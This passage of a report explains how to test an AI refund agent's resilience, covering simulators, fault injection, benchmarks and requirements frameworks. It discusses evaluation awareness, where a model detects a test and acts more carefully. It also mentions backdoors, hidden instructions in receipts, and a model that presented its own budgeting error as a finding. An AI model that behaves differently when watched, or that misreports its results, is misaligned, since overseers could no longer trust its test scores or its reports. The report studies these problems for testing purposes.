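| Live exercise | Live | Complete | Chosen, and kept mild | Real, sometimes forewarned | Real, so the bank caps them |

A fixed question set is easy to run and repeat, and it is enough to test whether the agent understands the refund policy. It can't test recovery, because nothing the agent does affects the next question.

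Replayed logs preserve real requests, including their spelling mistakes and timing, but a recorded customer cannot answer a new question. If last year's agent asked for an order number and today's asks for a photograph of the receipt, the log still supplies an order number. Vehicle engineers call this open-loop testing, as opposed to closed-loop testing, in which the surroundings respond to what the system does. The difference matters for resilience because an agent's first reaction to a fault often determines what it faces next. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies of driving systems in which different inputs caused failures in the two kinds of testing.

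In a simulated environment, a system's actions affect what happens next. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) describes a software simulation with six linked components, including a document search, a language model and a set of tools. The researchers injected 23 faults, such as an extra delay of 200 milliseconds, and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each candidate safeguard. They measured how many components a failure reached, how long detection and repair took, and what share of simultaneous requests was affected. Nobody could run these tests on a working bank. But the simulation used GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, small models that are well behind those of late 2026, so a firm with a newer model should expect its agent to react differently to the same faults.

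A physical testbed uses real equipment at a reduced scale. For the bank, this might be a spare set of servers where an engineer can physically unplug a cable. The reduced scale still differs from real conditions, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that success on a model car doesn't by itself carry over to a full-size one.

In shadow operation, the agent receives live requests and proposes decisions that nobody carries out, while the existing system handles the requests. This is the best source of realistic workload, but it is open-loop, meaning the agent's decisions don't affect what happens next. The agent therefore never has to correct its own mistakes, such as a double payment. A shadow test may also run for a year before a serious outage occurs.

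Only a live exercise includes everything. The bank deliberately cuts the ledger connection, perhaps for five minutes and for 1 percent of requests, with a cap on the value of each refund. These limits protect customers, but the exercise therefore cannot show what happens in an hour-long outage that affects everyone. Staff who know the date of the exercise may also be more alert than usual.

No setting covers both severe disturbances and real consequences, so the bank will need simulation for the severe ones, and then a check of how far the simulator can be trusted.

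### Validating a simulator

Engineers validate a simulator by using it to predict results in the field and measuring how wrong the predictions are. Suppose the bank's agent has been through six real ledger outages. The testers recreate each outage on the mock ledger, record its simulated R over two hours, and only then look up its real R for the same length of time.

| Length of outage | Simulated R | Real R | Error |
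|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.95 | 0.93 | +0.02 |
| 8 minutes | 0.92 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| 12 minutes | 0.90 | 0.86 | +0.04 |
| 20 minutes | 0.82 | 0.79 | +0.03 |
| 45 minutes | 0.74 | 0.58 | +0.16 |
| 60 minutes | 0.70 | 0.49 | +0.21 |

For outages of up to 20 minutes, the simulator's results are slightly optimistic, by 0.025 on average and 0.04 at worst. For longer outages, they are badly wrong. The logs of the two long outages show that impatient customers sent their requests again and the agent treated each copy as a new claim. The simulated customers never resubmitted a request. The bank can therefore rely on the simulator for outages of 5 to 20 minutes, with a stated error, but should not use it for longer ones until it corrects how the simulated customers behave.

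The correlation between the two columns of R is 0.98, and the simulator puts all six outages in the right order. A high correlation shows that simulated and real results rise and fall together, but they can still be far apart. The simulator is good enough if the bank only wants to know which outages are worst, but not if it requires an R of at least 0.80, because the 20-minute outage passes in simulation and fails in reality. With errors of up to 0.04, the bank should require at least 0.84 on the mock ledger. Even that margin is rough, since it comes from four outages and the fifth may be worse.

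Testers need separate outages for tuning the simulator and for checking it. If they adjust the simulated customers until all six rows match, they have calibrated the simulator, and they need a seventh outage to validate it. A new version of the agent can also invalidate the old check. For example, if the new version messages each customer during an outage, its score depends on how the simulator handles customers' replies, which made no difference before.

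It helps to use more than one measure of error when comparing a test with real conditions. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) compares results from a driving platform that combines virtual and physical elements with road data, using correlation, size of error and frequency patterns, among other measures. Traffic on the platform moved in broadly the same way as on the road but oscillated more. The paper describes the discrepancies as acceptable, which is reasonable if the platform is used to study average speed but less so if it is used to study sudden braking.

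### Simulation in the UN's vehicle rules

Vehicle regulators have a written procedure for this kind of check. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that sets vehicle rules for dozens of countries. Its rules for driver control assistance systems, which help steer and brake while the driver stays responsible, include an annex on the credibility of simulation. The version published on EUR-Lex recommends assessing five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users have the right training, and whether it suits its purpose.

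A manufacturer starts by stating what the simulation is for, what it assumes and where it stops being valid. It then considers how much harm a wrong decision could do and how much the decision depends on the simulation. Simulations that score high on both need the full assessment. The bank's simulation would need very little assessment if it only helped choose the wording of an apology, but a lot if it helped decide whether the agent may pay refunds without approval.

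Next, the manufacturer looks for errors in the software and varies the simulator's settings to find which affect the results most. It then compares the simulation with reality. The comparison can use single values (such as how often the system detects an object), changes over time (position, speed) and changes of state (the moment when braking starts). The manufacturer sets the required level of agreement in advance, for a list of scenarios that should cover the system's limits as far as possible.

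The last step is to estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and basic structure, and how much these could together shift the result. The more uncertain the result, the larger the safety margin. An outside assessor audits the documents and may also run tests. If simulated and physical results differ too much, the assessor can ask for either to be repeated, and the manufacturer has to explain the difference.

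The bank could copy most of this procedure, but the annex leaves gaps. It sets no minimum level of agreement, so the manufacturer proposes and justifies its own tolerance. It also advises assessors not to replace the manufacturer's judgement of its staff's expertise with their own. A more serious gap for resilience is that the rules' public-road tests don't have to cover safety-critical or failure-related scenarios. There are good reasons not to stage a brake failure in traffic, but the manufacturer then has to check its simulations of failures on a test track or against past incidents, which usually provide fewer cases.

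In June 2026 the UN forum adopted rules for fully automated vehicles. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers' testing will have to meet strict credibility criteria and that officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the simulation engineer Elliot London writes that the draft called for quality in proportion to the risk and an explanation of any discrepancy between simulated and real results, but prescribed no level of fidelity. London works for a company that sells simulators and so has an interest in demanding rules, but the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) fit this account. They describe drafts that rely more on the manufacturer's safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and on monitoring vehicles in use than on pass marks.

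London suspects that the regulators avoided a threshold because there is still no standard way to measure a simulation's quality. If so, two manufacturers could both satisfy the rules with simulators of very different accuracy. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineers' association SAE proposed in April 2026 that authorities' confirmatory tests should verify the accuracy of a manufacturer's results, except for real-world tests that cannot be precisely replicated.

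### A manufacturing testbed

Zeng, Lourentzou and colleagues built one of the few testbeds designed specifically for AI resilience, as part of FAIR, a 2025 framework for factories. The testbed's AI system judges the quality of circuits made by aerosol jet printing, which sprays fine droplets of conductive ink. Wang, Jin and Kang (2025) later analysed data from the testbed in *Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System*. Jin worked on both papers.

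The testbed starts from 95 real print samples. Each has readings from six sources, such as gas flow and nozzle vibration, and a label that marks the circuit as acceptable or not based on its electrical resistance. The researchers added four artificial signals with almost no predictive value to make the task more like a real factory's. They then used an algorithm to expand the samples into data for five virtual printers. Five small computers near the virtual printers classify the samples, and each can use any of three neural networks.

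The experiment varied these hazards:

| Hazard | Settings |
|---|---|
| Sensors contaminated or failed | 0, 10 or 20 percent |
| Signal compared with noise | high or low |
| Change in the distribution of the inputs | none, medium or high |
| Balance between the two quality labels | 40–60, 25–75 or 10–90 |
| Faulty processing pipelines | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Failed computers, failed communication | various percentages |

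The testbed's full factorial design tests every combination of settings, which gave 1,458 hazard scenarios. This is a strength because it can reveal whether noisy data does more damage when sensors have also failed.

However, any nonzero level of computer or communication failure stopped the AI system completely, so Wang and colleagues removed those two hazards from their analysis. That left 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 combinations of settings, a ninth of the original 1,458. Removing them was sensible, because a regression can't reveal much from runs that all end in total failure. But a resilience test is meant to examine events like a total stop. Either the system had no backup, which its owner would want to know, or the testbed exaggerated the effect of a single failure. A comparison with a real factory would show which one is true.

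Wang and colleagues' own contribution is a statistical method. Hazards produce wild readings, and ordinary regression lets a few of these distort the estimated effect of everything else. Their method gives each run a weight that shrinks as the run departs from the fitted line:

weight ∝ exp(−α × residual² ÷ 2σ²)

The residual is a run's distance from the line, σ is the typical size of that distance, and α sets how much the method reduces the weight of outliers. All runs count equally when α is 0, but when α is 1, a run three σ from the line gets about 1 percent of the weight of a run on the line.

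On artificial data with 5 or 10 percent of entries corrupted, the method stayed accurate while lasso, a common form of regression, became much worse. On clean data, it predicted about as well as lasso but was clearly worse at identifying which variables mattered. On the testbed's 14,901 observations, it predicted both computing time and classification quality better than lasso and a rival robust method, over 100 random splits of the data. Wang and colleagues report these prediction errors but not how much damage each hazard did, so a factory manager can't learn from the paper whether to address sensors or noise first.

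The weighting suits questions about typical effects. But in a resilience experiment, a run far from the line may be the one in which the system collapsed, and the method gives that run almost no weight. Anyone who uses the method should list the runs with the lowest weights and examine each one.

The test data came from the same testbed as the training data, so the comparison shows that the method can predict results on the testbed, but not whether those results would hold in a factory. The sensor readings come from a real source, but an algorithm created all the differences between the five printers, and a missed defect has no consequences. A first validation would need few resources compared with the original experiment. Researchers could disconnect a tenth of the sensors on a working printer and check whether classification quality falls as much as the testbed predicts.

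### Evidence that the setting changes the result

Some of the best recent evidence comes from tests of ability rather than resilience. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met this standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A firm that compared them only on the index would have missed this difference.

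An earlier round of the same project suggests why. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observed that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and that benchmarks tend to favour tasks that are easy to grade. The 17-point gap therefore reflects different kinds of task and a different way of grading, as well as more realistic conditions. It is good evidence that a benchmark tie can hide a practical difference. But because it also comes from one organisation's work, it is weak evidence of how large that difference would be at a bank.

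The same round produced a false alarm. GPT-6 Astra, which had to run a small experiment on other models, set their token budget (the amount of text they could generate) so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Human testers can make this mistake too. If the bank's test harness (the program that runs the agent and records its actions) stops every case after ten minutes, an agent that needs twelve minutes to recover will look like one that never recovers.

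A test's configuration can matter as much as its task. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI compares models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. To make the comparison fair, it used a generic harness and left out protections that its customers normally have, such as automatic review of actions. It says the model does better with the protections on. The stripped-down test is the right one for comparing models, but a customer who wants to know how the product will behave needs a test that includes the protections.

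The easiest way to resolve a dispute over configuration is to run the test again. In November 2026, NPR reported on a nonprofit's test of how chatbots answer questions about voting, in which Claude did badly. Anthropic objected that the testers had partly used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The testers replied that they had got comparable results through the ordinary website, which makes the interface an unlikely explanation for the errors. The objection was fair, and the testers could answer it only because they had results from both the interface and the website.

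In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that one of its simulated networks had a setup error and no active defenders. Both problems limit what the results imply about a defended network.

### Evaluation awareness

A more awkward problem is that differences between tests and real use may let a model detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A customer called Test User 7, a ledger on which every balance is a round number, or an outage that begins exactly at the tenth case could all reveal the test.

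The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read the model's written reasoning and count the trials in which it mentions a test, but this misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. Researchers can also show the model a mixture of real and test transcripts and ask which are which. This measures what the model can tell when asked, which may be more than it considers during an ordinary task. If they have access to the model's internal activity, they can train a classifier to detect a pattern associated with tests, though the classifier may respond to something else that test transcripts share, such as their length. A rate of evaluation awareness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured, and rates from different methods aren't comparable.

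Nor does the rate alone give the error in a resilience score, because a model can recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway. Let p be the share of test cases that the agent takes for a test, and q the share of live cases that it takes for one. Let a be its score when it suspects a test and b its score when it doesn't. Then:

error in the test score = (p − q) × (a − b)

Suppose the bank's agent suspects a test in half of the trials but in only 5 percent of live cases. It gets 95 percent of cases right when it suspects one, because it checks the ledger twice, and 75 percent otherwise. The test gives a score of 0.85, while customers experience 0.76. The error is 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09. If the agent behaved the same in both situations, the error would be zero however often it suspected a test. (The formula assumes that the cases it finds suspicious are no harder or easier than the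 others.)

Measures that compare disturbed with undisturbed performance can also be distorted when the disturbance itself alerts the agent that it is being tested. Suppose an agent scores 0.90 in normal work and would score 0.60 in a real outage, a true ratio of 0.67. If a staged outage makes it suspicious and more careful, it might score 0.72, which would raise the ratio to 0.80. If it had been suspicious from the start, its normal score might also have risen, cancelling out part of the error.

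A test can also understate an agent's resilience, because an agent that thinks the money is imaginary may be careless with it. The worst case is an agent that mistakes a real outage for a drill and keeps paying. That would itself be a failure of resilience, and no test score would reveal it unless the testers also looked at q.

More realistic tests should help by bringing p closer to q. The bank can replace invented customers with disguised copies of real ones, use the live agent's exact instructions, and start outages at irregular times. But some clues may remain after the obvious ones are removed, and the agent may mention tests less often without suspecting them any less. The bank should therefore measure p again after each improvement. It should also compare the agent's behaviour on the same type of case in the test environment and in shadow operation. If the agent checks the ledger twice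 in one and once in the other, something about the setting is affecting it, though not necessarily evaluation awareness.

### When is a test realistic enough?

Realism costs money, and most differences between a mock ledger and a real one are harmless. A sensible rule is to match real conditions only where a difference could change the decision. The UN annex similarly defines abstraction as keeping the essential aspects of a system and ignoring the rest, on the assumption that the omissions don't significantly affect the intended use.

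A crude test is often enough. Suppose a bank tests an AI agent on a mock ledger that is easier than the real one. If the agent pays people twice, the bank can reject it without building a more realistic test, provided the mock ledger didn't cause the error. A pass would be much weaker evidence. If a test is harsher than reality, a pass is reassuring, but a failure may be a false alarm.

Where the answer is less obvious, the bank can vary the doubtful feature and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the bank requires an R of at least 0.80 and doesn't know how many customers resend their requests during an outage. The agent's R is 0.86 if nobody does, 0.83 if a fifth do and 0.77 if two fifths do. The resend rate could change the decision, so the bank should find out the rate. If using real shop names instead of invented ones changes R by less than 0.01, the bank can keep the invented names.

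But the answer applies only to one decision. A simulator good enough for refunds of up to $20 may not be good enough when the bank raises the limit to $2,000, and another bank with a stricter threshold can't rely on the first bank's conclusion. Two features may also matter in combination even if neither matters alone.

More fundamentally, testers can only vary the features they have thought of. The bank learned about resent requests from the 45-minute outage. Before that, its engineers would have varied the ledger's speed, the wording of the requests and perhaps the number of staff on duty, found that the decision never changed, and concluded that the simulator was realistic enough.

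## Which disturbances should a test include, and how are they introduced?

The risk team's list of 40 disturbances omitted resent requests. Testers usually draw up such lists from incident records, threat analysis and the structure of the system, and each source reveals disturbances that the others don't.

### Building the list

Incident records are a natural place to start, because everything in them has already happened. One bank will have few records of its own, but it can use other people's. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used public records to study faults in agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. They collected bug reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public projects and had a language model sort 57,240 discussion threads,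 of which about 14,800 described a failure. Of the faults they could fully classify, 91 percent were permanent, meaning they lasted until someone repaired them, and 71 percent produced an explicit error message.

Those shares count only the faults people report. Developers rarely file a bug report when a tool stalls once and then works again, so temporary faults are almost certainly more common than the 0.75 percent in the sample. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat their list as a stress test rather than an estimate of failure rates.

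Threat analysis starts from the attacker. *Adversarial machine learning*, a NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The bank can use these categories to work out what different attackers could do. A fraudster with only a customer account could hide instructions in a receipt. A dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, while training the model. A backdoor might never appear in the bank's incident log, because a good one goes unnoticed.

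Engineers can also choose disturbances by working from a diagram of the system. Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a presentation by the engineer Yury Niño, does this for a bank's conversational agent, using a method of hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers name the losses they can't accept, draw which component controls which, and look for commands that would be dangerous if, for example, they came too late or without permission. One hazard identified in the presentation is that the software linking the agent to the bank's systems times out while the agent is still trying to complete the transaction. The proposed test adds a five-second delay to every call during a rush of requests. Another test involves no malfunction. A customer mentions buying a laptop if this month's savings go well, and the agent fails if it buys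 the laptop. The presentation gives no results for these experiments, so it is evidence that the method produces sensible disturbances, but not that they exposed any faults.

Shelby points out that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires resilience testing and covers any AI system that supports a financial service, so banks in the EU have little choice about doing some of this work.

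### Sorting the list

Sorting the entries makes gaps easier to see. The bank could sort them by cause, place, duration and visibility, as in these illustrative examples:

| Disturbance | Cause | Place | Duration | Visible to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger connection drops | Accidental | Infrastructure | Ten minutes | Yes |
| Policy index is out of date | Accidental | Data | Until someone rebuilds it | No |
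| Ledger reply has the wrong currency | Accidental | Tools | One call | No |
| Supplier's update changes how the model reads the rules | Accidental | Model | Until someone reverses it | No |
| Receipt contains hidden instructions | Deliberate | Data | One case | Sometimes |
| Tired reviewer approves everything | Accidental | People | Last hour of each shift | No |

The cause of a disturbance affects how testers should time it. They can schedule a cable failure at random, but a simulated fraudster should act when it would do the most harm, as a real one would, and may change tactics after each defence. The duration of a disturbance affects how the agent should respond, since retrying helps with a brief fault but wastes time on a permanent one.

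The evidence suggests that visibility deserves the most attention. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, ran nine models on 400 tasks, each with no fault and with four kinds of fault. They counted a recovery when the agent retried successfully, found another route, or stopped sensibly because there was none. Even with instructions warning that tools might fail, the average recovery rates differed enormously:

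| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error message | 81% | 38% |
| Tool returns a plausible but wrong answer | 28% | 18% |

The nine models included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine recovered less often from wrong answers than from error messages, though newer models may well do better. With temporary wrong answers, adding the one-paragraph warning to the instructions raised the share of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 7 percent to 43 percent. A bank should therefore test its agent with exactly the instructions it has in real use.

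In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a similar pattern with different faults. The five agents they tested passed 92 percent of the scenarios in which a tool timed out, refused access or otherwise malfunctioned, and 92 percent of those involving attacks, but only 48 percent of those in which the data was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or missing. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's pass rate on timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten but barely helped with stale data, because a retry returns the same data. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data scenarios themselves and present the finding as a hypothesis, though its agreement with the results of Zhu and colleagues makes it a fairly strong one.

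How severe a fault looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Gou Tan and colleagues built AgentChaos (2026), a toolkit that tampers with the language model's replies. They report that cut-off and empty replies did more harm than more severe faults because they spread unnoticed, and that attempts to diagnose cut-off replies were right only 4.3 percent of the time.

### FAIREST

A sorted list of disturbances does not specify what the system should do when each one occurs. FAIREST, a framework that Virginia Tech researchers developed with US defence funding, is a method for turning disturbances into testable requirements. The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a research network, published the final report in December 2025 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology*.

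FAIREST calls a disturbance a "catalyst" and divides catalysts into adversarial and non-adversarial types, each with its own attributes. The bank's doctored receipt would be adversarial and its outdated index non-adversarial. The taxonomy is meant partly to give testers material for designing experiments.

The method itself consists of nine "testable requirements elicitation elements", or topics on which a team should write requirements. A project summary, SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), names eight. The bank might apply them like this:

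| Element | Possible requirement for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Degradation detection | Flag a ledger fault within two minutes |
| Root cause attribution | Distinguish a ledger outage from a payment-tool outage |
| Response | Stop paying within ten seconds of the flag |
| Evaluation | Check every interrupted refund before resuming |
| Operator confidence | Staff correctly accept or reject the agent's alerts in nine drills out of ten |
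| Operator readiness | A trained person takes over within five minutes |
| Execution assurance | Confirm that the payment tool received the stop command |
| Retesting | Repeat the outage test after every repair |

The elements fall into three phases: resilience planning, resilient response, and human-AI teaming. The elements are interconnected and have no fixed order. For example, if staff need 20 minutes to take over in drills, the bank has to go back to planning and decide what the agent should do in the meantime.

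FAIREST grew out of FOREST, an earlier framework for operational resilience in defence systems. Beling and Standard (2022), in *Measurable Requirements for Operational Resilience*, describe how FOREST breaks a system's response to adversity into testable elements that cover people and decisions as well as technology. They caution that such requirements measure components, and that evaluators need other test data to judge the resilience of the whole system. The refund agent could meet all eight requirements above and still score badly on R, perhaps because checking the interrupted refunds takes all afternoon. Beling and Standard also point out that many standard tests only change a system's surroundings, whereas resilience tests have to change its internal state. Testers at the bank, for example, have to stop the agent partway through a batch of refunds, because sending it odd messages won't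 leave the batch half-finished.

SERC demonstrated FAIREST on a simulation in which several agents cross a minefield and visibility drops. According to the project summary, the strategy based on FAIREST hit fewer mines than the degraded model did. The summary gives no counts, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The degraded model is also an easy baseline to beat, since a system that responds to poor visibility should do better than one that doesn't.

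A single simulated case like this can show that someone can use the method to get from a named disturbance to a test with a sensible result, but not that FAIREST finds problems competent engineers would otherwise miss. To find that out, two teams would have to plan tests for the same system, one with the framework and one without, and compare the faults they found. The minefield case also covers only one accidental disturbance, and SERC leaves modelling cyberattacks to future work.

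### Fault injection

Testers cause faults on purpose because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. To test an agent, they usually place a small program between it and its tools. Iannillo and colleagues' program reads each call, passes on or alters the reply, and logs what it did. A random-number generator with a fixed starting value (a seed) determines whether the program interferes, so another tester can get the same faults as long as the agent makes the same calls.

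Suppose the bank wants to inject three faults. To simulate a slow tool, the program holds back the payment tool's reply for 30 seconds after the money has moved. A good agent checks the ledger before it tries the payment again. To simulate a corrupted field, the program changes "EUR" to "USD" in one ledger reply. A good agent notices that the customer's receipt is in euros. To simulate a stale document index, testers replace the index that the agent searches for refund rules with last year's copy, in which the refund window is still 30 days. The agent then finds a genuine, well-written rule, and only the date on the document suggests that it no longer applies.

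*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault only if the agent could find evidence against it before relying on it. If a receipt didn't show the currency, for example, an agent would have no evidence that the currency field was corrupted and couldn't be expected to catch the error. One of the benchmark's faults blocks a change to an airline reservation while the tool returns "success". The agent can discover the problem by reading the reservation again.

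But the agent may not check the evidence in time. In 44 of their runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27. An agent that tells customers they've been paid before it reads the ledger needs to check earlier, but earlier checks won't help one that reads the ledger first and still tells them so.

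Testers also have to check the log to confirm that the fault happened, or they will count runs without a fault as evidence of resilience. In 55 of Iannillo and colleagues' 450 runs with fault injection switched on, no fault occurred, in some cases because the agent answered from memory without calling a tool. Leaving out those runs increased the average loss of quality from 60 to 67 percent.

Mazumder and Lia test whether a repair works by recording a normal run, replaying it with one tool reply changed, and then repeating the same fault with the repair applied. This makes any difference between runs easier to trace to the fault or the repair. But once the agent takes a different path, it makes calls that aren't in the recording, and those have to go to the real tools.

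The most relevant experiment for the bank may be the one in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026). Xu interrupted the software that carries out an agent's actions, sometimes just after an action had taken effect but before the software had recorded it. In 200 cases of crashes and repeated requests, three simpler versions of the software each duplicated an action 117 times. The full version, which gives each action a permanent identifier and checks what happened after a crash, never duplicated an action.

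Xu then switched off the check but kept the identifiers. There were still no duplicates, but after all 100 crashes of this kind the software couldn't tell whether the action had happened. At the bank, nobody would be paid twice, but customers asking about their refunds would get no answer. The protection also slowed the software down. The full version handled about a seventh as many actions in the same time as the least protected one. Xu used recorded model outputs and a test system for alerts and support tickets, so the results are about the software around the model and don't show how a model would explain the problem to a customer.

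Testers can also inject deliberate disturbances. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) has testers make a model fail through a simulated backdoor attack to check that the monitoring system detects the failure. The monitor must not be given information about what the fault is, so *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) removes all fault labels from its logs before diagnostic tools search them for the fault.

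### From 150 incidents to 23 faults

*Compound AI System Reliability* follows the whole route from incident records to injected faults. Its researchers collected 150 incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. Each involved at least two AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or triggered a call to an engineer. They sorted the incidents into 23 types of failure, in five groups according to where the trouble began:

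| Where the failure began | Share of incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | 25.3% | The index goes stale |
| Text generation | 20.7% | The model makes up an answer from irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 19.3% | One slow tool holds up everything else |
| Orchestration (coordinating the steps) | 18.7% | The system retries without end |
| Links between components | 16.0% | One component misreads another's data format |

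In one incident, an automatic job rebuilt a document index with a different model from the one that encoded users' questions. The search still returned documents, but most were irrelevant, and the system wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. Silent failures like this one made up 51 percent of the incidents and took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true share may be higher, because the sample couldn't include failures that nobody noticed.

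The researchers then injected one fault of each type into their six-component simulation to test possible safeguards. Circuit breakers, which stop calls to a component after repeated errors, cut the average spread of a failure from 3.8 components to 0.4. Giving each component its own memory and connections reduced the share of affected requests from 78 to 28 percent. Quality checks between components caught 73 percent of silent degradation. With three or more safeguards, average recovery time fell from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes.

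That last comparison makes the safeguards look better than they are, as the researchers acknowledge, because the baseline had monitoring but didn't even retry after a growing delay, which is common practice. They also designed the safeguards for the same types of failure they injected, so the experiment doesn't show how the safeguards would handle types missing from the 150 incidents. The age of the simulation's language models probably matters little for separate memory pools but more for quality checks, since a newer model might notice irrelevant documents by itself.

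### Fault-injection benchmarks for agents

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) varies how many times the agent repeats a task, how heavily testers reword the request, and how often the agent's tools fail, all at the same time. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9 percent under normal conditions to 88.1 percent with reworded requests and 84.0 percent with both rewording and tool failures.

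Gupta also concludes that rate limits, where a tool refuses calls because it has received too many, do the most damage, but the evidence is weak. Gupta tested each kind of fault in 80 runs. Five runs failed with rate limits and one failed with timeouts, a difference that could easily be chance.

Iannillo and colleagues' experiment is stronger, because it is larger and its mix of faults follows the one in their 57,240 threads. They ran two open-weight models with three agent frameworks on 25 tasks, three times in each of three conditions, or 1,350 runs in all. Injected faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet only 30 of the 450 runs with faults failed to finish, so a company that monitored only completion would have noticed little wrong. The larger model, with about six times as many parameters, kept no larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. But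 the margin of error was wide and both models came from the same family, so this doesn't settle whether larger models cope better.

Because most reported faults are permanent, their realistic mixture produced only 9 temporary or intermittent faults among the 1,905 that occurred during the runs, too few to draw conclusions about those types. Testers can avoid this by testing every type equally often and then weighting the scores by how often each type occurs in practice. Suppose the refund agent scores 0.4 with permanent faults and 0.8 with temporary ones. If 91 percent of real faults are permanent and the rest are temporary, its expected score is 0.91 × 0.4 + 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.44. If the bank later learns that only half are permanent, it can recalculate the score as 0.60 without running the tests again.

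### Combined disturbances

Disturbances often occur together, but most of these benchmarks inject them separately. Mazumder and Lia change one reply at a time, and Zhu and colleagues leave cascading failures to later work. AgentChaos combines faults, and its developers report that corrupting content in several ways at once lowered performance by 86 percent in the worst case.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. Suppose the bank varies four factors, each with three levels: the ledger, the policy documents, the customer's message and the staff. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, and 20 trials of each would mean 1,620 trials. Pairwise testing includes every combination of two levels from different factors at least once, and it needs only nine tests, or 180 trials:

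| Test | Ledger | Policy documents | Message | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Current | Clear | Available |
| 2 | Normal | Outdated | Garbled | Overloaded |
| 3 | Normal | Missing | Hidden instruction | Absent |
| 4 | Slow | Current | Garbled | Absent |
| 5 | Slow | Outdated | Hidden instruction | Available |
| 6 | Slow | Missing | Clear | Overloaded |
| 7 | Down | Current | Hidden instruction | Overloaded |
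| 8 | Down | Outdated | Clear | Absent |
| 9 | Down | Missing | Garbled | Available |

Four factors with three levels each form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 54 pairwise combinations to cover. Each test covers six of them, so at least nine tests are needed, and nine can be chosen to cover all 54 without repeats. The number of tests saved grows quickly with more factors. Ten factors at three levels have 59,049 full combinations, but fewer than 20 tests can cover every pairwise combination.

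If test 5 fails, the cause could be the slow ledger, the outdated documents, the hidden instruction or some combination of them. To find the cause, testers can return one factor at a time to normal and see when the failure disappears.

Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose the agent retries payments when the ledger is slow. The current policy requires it to check for an earlier refund first, but last year's policy doesn't. Staff spot duplicates when they are available. Customers are paid twice only if the ledger is slow, the documents are outdated and the staff are absent. Each pair of these conditions appears in the table, but all three never appear together, so the agent could pass all nine tests. The table covers only 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations. Covering them all takes 27 tests, which the bank could probably run, but those tests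 could still miss a failure that needs four conditions.

The table also leaves out order. If the policy documents go out of date before the ledger fails, the agent may queue payments based on the old rules and make them when the ledger returns, even if someone has corrected the documents by then. This problem doesn't arise if the documents go out of date after the outage. Four disturbances can start in 24 orders, and the gaps between them can be any length. Timing matters even for a single fault. A crash just before a payment can leave a customer without a refund, while a crash just after it can lead to a double payment, so Xu specified the exact point of each interruption.

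### Disturbances that nobody listed

Even if testers combine the entries well, the list covers only disturbances that somebody thought of. Liu holds that a resilience score has meaning only relative to the challenge that produced it. The refund agent's R of 0.82 therefore applies only to one particular ledger outage, and a good average over 40 disturbances is still weak evidence of how the agent would handle a different one.

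The bank can at least estimate how incomplete its records are. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method that estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If the bank has recorded 60 incidents and nine of them are the only one of their type, that chance is about 9/60, or 15 percent. The method assumes that future incidents come from the same mixture as past ones, but fraudsters have a strong incentive to change their methods.

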